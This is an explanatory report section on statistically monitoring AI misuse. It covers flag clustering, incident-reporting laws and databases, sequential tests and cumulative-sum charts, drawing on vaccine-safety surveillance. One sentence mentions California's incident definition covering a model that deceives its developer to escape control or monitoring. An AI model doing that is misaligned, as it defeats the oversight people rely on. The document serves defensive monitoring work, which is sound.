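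It may be better to cluster only the conversations that a broad, sensitive detector has flagged as possibly harmful, without specifying the kind of harm. Ten similar requests could go unnoticed among 100 million conversations but form a visible group among 100,000 suspicious ones. The clusters can also supply the missing columns in the 2×2 table. If messages for invented dating profiles made up 1% of conversations from accounts with disposable email addresses and 0.1% of the rest, the ratio of 10 would be worth investigating even though no one had defined that category. The company would have to keep the same clusters from week to week, because redrawing them on every run can make a topic seem to grow when only its boundary has moved.

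### Reports from people outside the company

Victims, police officers and security researchers can notice harms that a company has no detector or cluster for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were problems with running the services, so the share for misuse could be very different.

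Drug companies must report suspected side effects, and some experts want similar rules for AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend *adverse event reporting*, a system for collecting reports of harm after a model is released. They argue that no safety policy can prevent every serious harm, and that existing regulators could already act on many of the problems such reports reveal.

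The laws so far cover only severe cases. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, such as deaths, major property damage and violations of fundamental rights. Companies have two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition.

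California's definition covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, even if nobody was hurt, but it has no equivalent for misuse by users. If a company caught someone who had obtained detailed help with a weapon but had not yet built it, neither the European nor the Californian definition would clearly require a report. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of *near misses*, events that almost caused harm, and that AI has no widely used system for doing so. Near misses are especially useful for learning about rare harms because they happen more often than the harms themselves.

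Several public databases try to fill the gap. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from anyone and include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from news coverage and counts only harm that has happened. The three would therefore have different totals for the same year. Editors of the AI Incident Database can classify incidents under several schemes, but no one has applied any of these schemes to every incident.

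These databases have all the biases of drug reports. Journalists write more about famous companies, several articles can describe one event, and the databases don't record how many people used each product. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using disproportionality to compare the safety of two drugs, and the same should apply to comparing two AI companies by their incident counts. The databases are better suited to finding examples of a new harm, which a company can then search for in its own traffic.

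Sidhu and colleagues propose a standard template for reports and ask how reporting forms should balance fixed categories with free text. A form that lists only known harms would miss the same unforeseen kinds of misuse that the detectors miss, so forms need at least one box where people can describe what happened in their own words. Fixed fields for the model, the feature and the date would still make reports easier to compare and duplicates easier to remove.

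Sharing reports between companies could also reveal patterns too small for any one company to notice. Suppose five companies each have two flags for the same strange kind of misuse, where each would expect 0.01. Two flags are too few to pass the IC screen at any one company. Together they have ten flags where they would expect 0.05, and the lower limit of the pooled IC is about 3.2, which corresponds to about nine times the expected number. VigiBase pools drug reports across countries in this way, but AI companies have no comparable database of flags.

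## Telling a real increase from chance

Once a company has found a kind of misuse, it needs to know whether that misuse is growing. Weekly counts of rare harms are small, so chance alone can change them a lot. Suppose reviewers at the illustrative service confirm an average of two ransomware cases a week. Even if the underlying rate stays the same, they will confirm five or more in about one week in 19.

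### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

A standard statistical test calls a count significant if chance would produce one that high less than 5% of the time. That may be acceptable for a single test, but a company that repeats the test every week has 52 chances a year to be wrong. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real increases. If the company reacts only to weeks with seven or more cases, it will get a false alarm about once in 221 weeks. But if the true rate doubles to four a week, it will take nine weeks on average to see such a week. The company would also fail to react to three weeks in a row with five or six cases each, because this rule counts each week separately. Adding up the evidence over time is better, with a threshold that accounts for repeated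 checks.

### The maximised sequential test

Vaccine researchers needed such a method because delay could expose many more infants to harm. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) reports that more than 500,000 American infants received the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield before its withdrawal in 1999. The vaccine raised the risk of a dangerous bowel blockage more than twentyfold in the two weeks or so after vaccination. US researchers now check new vaccines weekly through the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which combines the records of several large health-care organisations.

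They use the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, developed by the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff. It compares c, the number of cases since monitoring began, with μ (mu), the number expected. If the true rate is R times the normal one, the observed count is R^c × e^((1 − R)μ) times as likely as it would be at the normal rate. The value of R that makes this largest is c/μ. Substituting it and taking the logarithm gives the test statistic, for c above μ:

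c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

The test signals an increase as soon as its statistic reaches a critical value. Analysts set this value in advance so that the chance of any false signal during the whole surveillance period is 5%.

Suppose the company confirms 11 ransomware cases in the first two weeks, when it expected four. The statistic is 11 × ln(11/4) − 7, or about 4.13. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give a critical value of 3.95 for surveillance that lasts until 100 cases are expected, which is 50 weeks at two a week. The 11 cases therefore count as a signal. If the company planned to continue until it expected 300 cases, nearly three years, the critical value would be 4.14 and 11 cases would fall just short. In a single test planned for those two weeks, nine cases would have been enough. The 50-week plan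 requires two more because the company checks every week.

In an older version of the test, analysts had to choose in advance how large an increase to look for. Davis recalls that the same data could lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether analysts had chosen a 20% increase or a doubling. The maximised test avoids this by estimating the increase from the data.

It does not account for monitoring many harms at once, so a company that tests for each kind of misuse separately needs a stricter critical value for each test.

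Kulldorff and Silva calculated that the 50-week test detects a doubling after 9.3 expected cases on average, or a little under five weeks at two expected cases a week. Detecting a 50% increase takes about 15 weeks, and detecting a tripling takes about a week and a half. They also found that requiring at least three to six cases before signaling often speeds up detection, because it allows a lower critical value.

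These times assume that the rate was already high when monitoring began. The test adds up everything since the start, so a long normal period delays detection of a later rise. If the rate doubled after 50 normal weeks, the 300-case version would take about four months to signal.

### A vaccine signal and its follow-up

In 2005 US regulators licensed MMRV, a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Weekly monitoring began in 2007 and detected more seizures than past rates predicted (Klein, Fireman and colleagues, 2010, *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*). After about 43,000 doses, given between February 2006 and August 2007, the data suggested that MMRV doubled the risk of febrile seizures (fits brought on by fever) 7 to 10 days after the injection, compared with the risk in children who received the chickenpox vaccine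 as a separate injection.

The researchers told the government's vaccine advisers in February 2008, two years after the first of those doses. The advisers then withdrew their stated preference for the combined vaccine, according to CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. Much of the delay was unrelated to the statistics, because monitoring started about a year after the first doses and about six months passed between the last doses in the analysis and the meeting.

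Klein and colleagues then checked whether the signal was real. Staff read the medical records without knowing which vaccine each child had received, and found that 87% of the 451 seizures they could check were febrile. The researchers also compared each child's risk soon after vaccination with the same child's risk later, which rules out many differences between the groups as explanations. With twice as many MMRV doses, the estimated risk was still 1.98 times as high, or one extra febrile seizure for every 2,300 doses. Klein and colleagues believe this was the first confirmation of a vaccine risk flagged by a real-time system.

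A smaller study by Merck, the manufacturer, had found a similar ratio of 2.3, but its 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 9.0, so it could not have shown an increase by itself. An AI company that checks a signal on one small group of customers may have the same problem.

### Cumulative-sum charts

The *cumulative-sum chart* is better suited to a rate that has been steady for a long time and could rise at any moment. Each week the company updates a running sum:

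new sum = old sum + this week's count − k

If the result is negative, the sum returns to zero, so quiet months cannot offset a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches a chosen limit. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard choice of k, called the reference value:

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

Here λ₀ is the usual weekly rate and λ₁ is the higher rate the company wants to detect. For a rise from two to four, k is 2.9, which rounds to 3. Suppose the next seven weekly counts are 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 3 and 6. The sum is then 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 3 and 6, so a chart with a limit of 5 raises an alarm in the seventh week, although no single week had seven cases.

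The table compares this chart with the simple weekly rule, assuming that cases arrive independently.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling from 2 to 4 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Any week with 5 or more cases | 19 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Any week with 7 or more cases | 221 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, limit of 4 | 85 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, limit of 5 | 190 weeks | 5 weeks |

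Raising the chart's limit from 4 to 5 delays detection by about one week and more than doubles the time between false alarms. Even then, the chance of a false alarm in any one year is about 24%, compared with 5% for the 50-week sequential test. A company could use the sequential test when it launches a model or feature and switch to a chart once it knows the usual rate.

Learning the usual rate takes a long time. A year of data at two cases a week gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4 cases a week. If the true rate is 2.4, the chart with a limit of 5 will raise a false alarm about once a year instead of once every 190 weeks. Heidema and colleagues found that when users set the limit from past data without allowing for this uncertainty, the time between false alarms was shorter than intended in 40% to 60% of instances. If the past data contain no cases, the usual calculation gives a limit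 of zero, so any case triggers an alarm.

Their own method sets a more cautious limit. In a retrospective test on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among returning travellers, a version that used expert knowledge detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. A cautious limit slows detection, so a company with little past data has to accept either more false alarms or more delay.

Both methods also assume that one case does not make another more likely, so here too the company should count accounts or linked groups rather than conversations.

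### When the count moves but misuse does not

A signal means the number of confirmed cases has changed, but it does not show why. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which applied these charts to the health of newborn babies, recommends starting every investigation by checking that the data are accurate.

When vaccine researchers tested their system on old records, an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what trials had found. According to Davis, health plans had probably become better at recording seizures while doctors were switching vaccines. After the researchers adjusted for that trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

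An AI company changes its products and detectors far more often than a health plan changes its records. The next table lists common causes of false trends.

| Change | Why the count moves | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New detector | It finds cases that the old one missed | Run both detectors on the same conversations from before and after the change |
| New model version | Different wording changes the detectors' error rates | Compare users of both versions in the same week, and have people label a sample from each |
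| Traffic growth | More users bring more cases at the same rate | Calculate the expected count from each week's traffic |
| Policy change | Reviewers count conversations they used to dismiss | Have reviewers judge one old sample under both policies |
| News story | Curious people copy the published request | Count near-copies separately and see whether other cases also rose |

A new model may also refuse fewer harmful requests. The company would then see a real increase in harmful use, even if users were asking for the same things as before. The company could check for this by sending the same set of harmful requests to the old and new models.

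Suppose a company replaces its ransomware detector, and confirmed cases rise from 8 in the four weeks before the change to 17 in the four weeks after. To check whether the new detector accounts for the rise, the company runs both detectors on all eight weeks of traffic.

| | Cases in the four weeks before | Cases in the four weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 8 | 9 |
| New detector | 15 | 17 |

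Each detector finds almost the same number in both periods, so the new detector explains most of the apparent doubling. But the counts are too small to rule out a real change. With 15 and 17 cases, the true rate could have fallen by about 40% or more than doubled. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days cannot extend the comparison to older conversations, so it should run both detectors side by side for several months before retiring the old one.

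Relabelling old conversations also affects the sequential test. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most such tests assume earlier data will not change. If a new detector adds cases to past weeks, the company should start a new test instead of continuing the old one with revised counts.

### Pinterest's alarms

Pinterest's daily sampling system compares seven-day averages and alerts an on-call employee if the rate moves by more than the smallest change the sample can reliably detect. The team relabels the sampled posts and, if it finds that the labelling model was at fault, corrects the published figures for the affected days. When highly viewed violations keep appearing in consecutive samples, specialists decide whether the cause is an unclear policy, a new threat or a labelling mistake.

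Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, labelling decisions and shifts in topic cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does. Labelling more posts does not remove the variation from those two sources. When Pinterest updates the risk scores it uses for sampling, it calculates the rate with both the old and new scores, and the two estimates should agree within their margins of error.

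This alarm works because Pinterest finds many violations every day. If a system normally found two cases a week, comparing one week with the next would reliably detect an increase only if the count rose to nearly eight. A cumulative-sum chart works better for such small counts, but Pinterest's checks after an alarm would still be useful.

### Phases of AI incidents

Public counts of AI incidents, with their media bias and missing usage figures, are harder to interpret. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow an approach that health agencies used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Instead of estimating an exact rate, they place each type of incident in one of six phases:

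1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated
4. Endemic (persistently common), unmitigated
5. Endemic, mitigated
6. Rare, mitigated

Each phase suggests a different response, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits. To decide which phase applies, analysts first correct the counts for late reports, the scale of use and media attention.

Abraham and colleagues tested this on self-driving cars in California, where companies must report every collision and the miles they drive. They assigned each month a phase twice, once from these records and once from media reports in the AI Incident Database. The two phases matched in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance, so media reports alone were almost no help in identifying which phase the cars were in.

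Raw counts of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but counts corrected for use of the software rose in March 2022. That date is uncertain because Abraham and colleagues had no record of how often people make deepfakes and instead estimated use from the number of users who had starred the software on the code-sharing site GitHub. The result held when they varied their settings, but there are no independent records to check it against.

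They conclude that experts should choose the phase, using the statistics as one input. This seems right, though they demonstrated it by reasoning through the self-driving case themselves, not by testing it with an independent panel.

### When one case is enough

A statistical signal is the wrong trigger for responding to a catastrophic harm. Suppose a company expects to confirm one serious nerve-agent case in ten years and plans to monitor for that long. For a monitoring period with one expected case, Kulldorff and Silva give a critical value of 2.85, which the test statistic must reach to signal an increase. A single case would be enough only if it came in the first 11 weeks. After that, a signal would require a second case, and after about two years even two cases would not produce one.

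The test is meant to detect a rise in the rate, and one case is little evidence of one. But one confirmed case is enough to justify blocking the account, finding out how the person got past the safeguards and searching old traffic for others who used the same method. This response is more urgent than deciding whether the rate has risen, and the company should make it even if one case is exactly what the usual rate predicts, because a catastrophe does the same damage whether or not it was expected.
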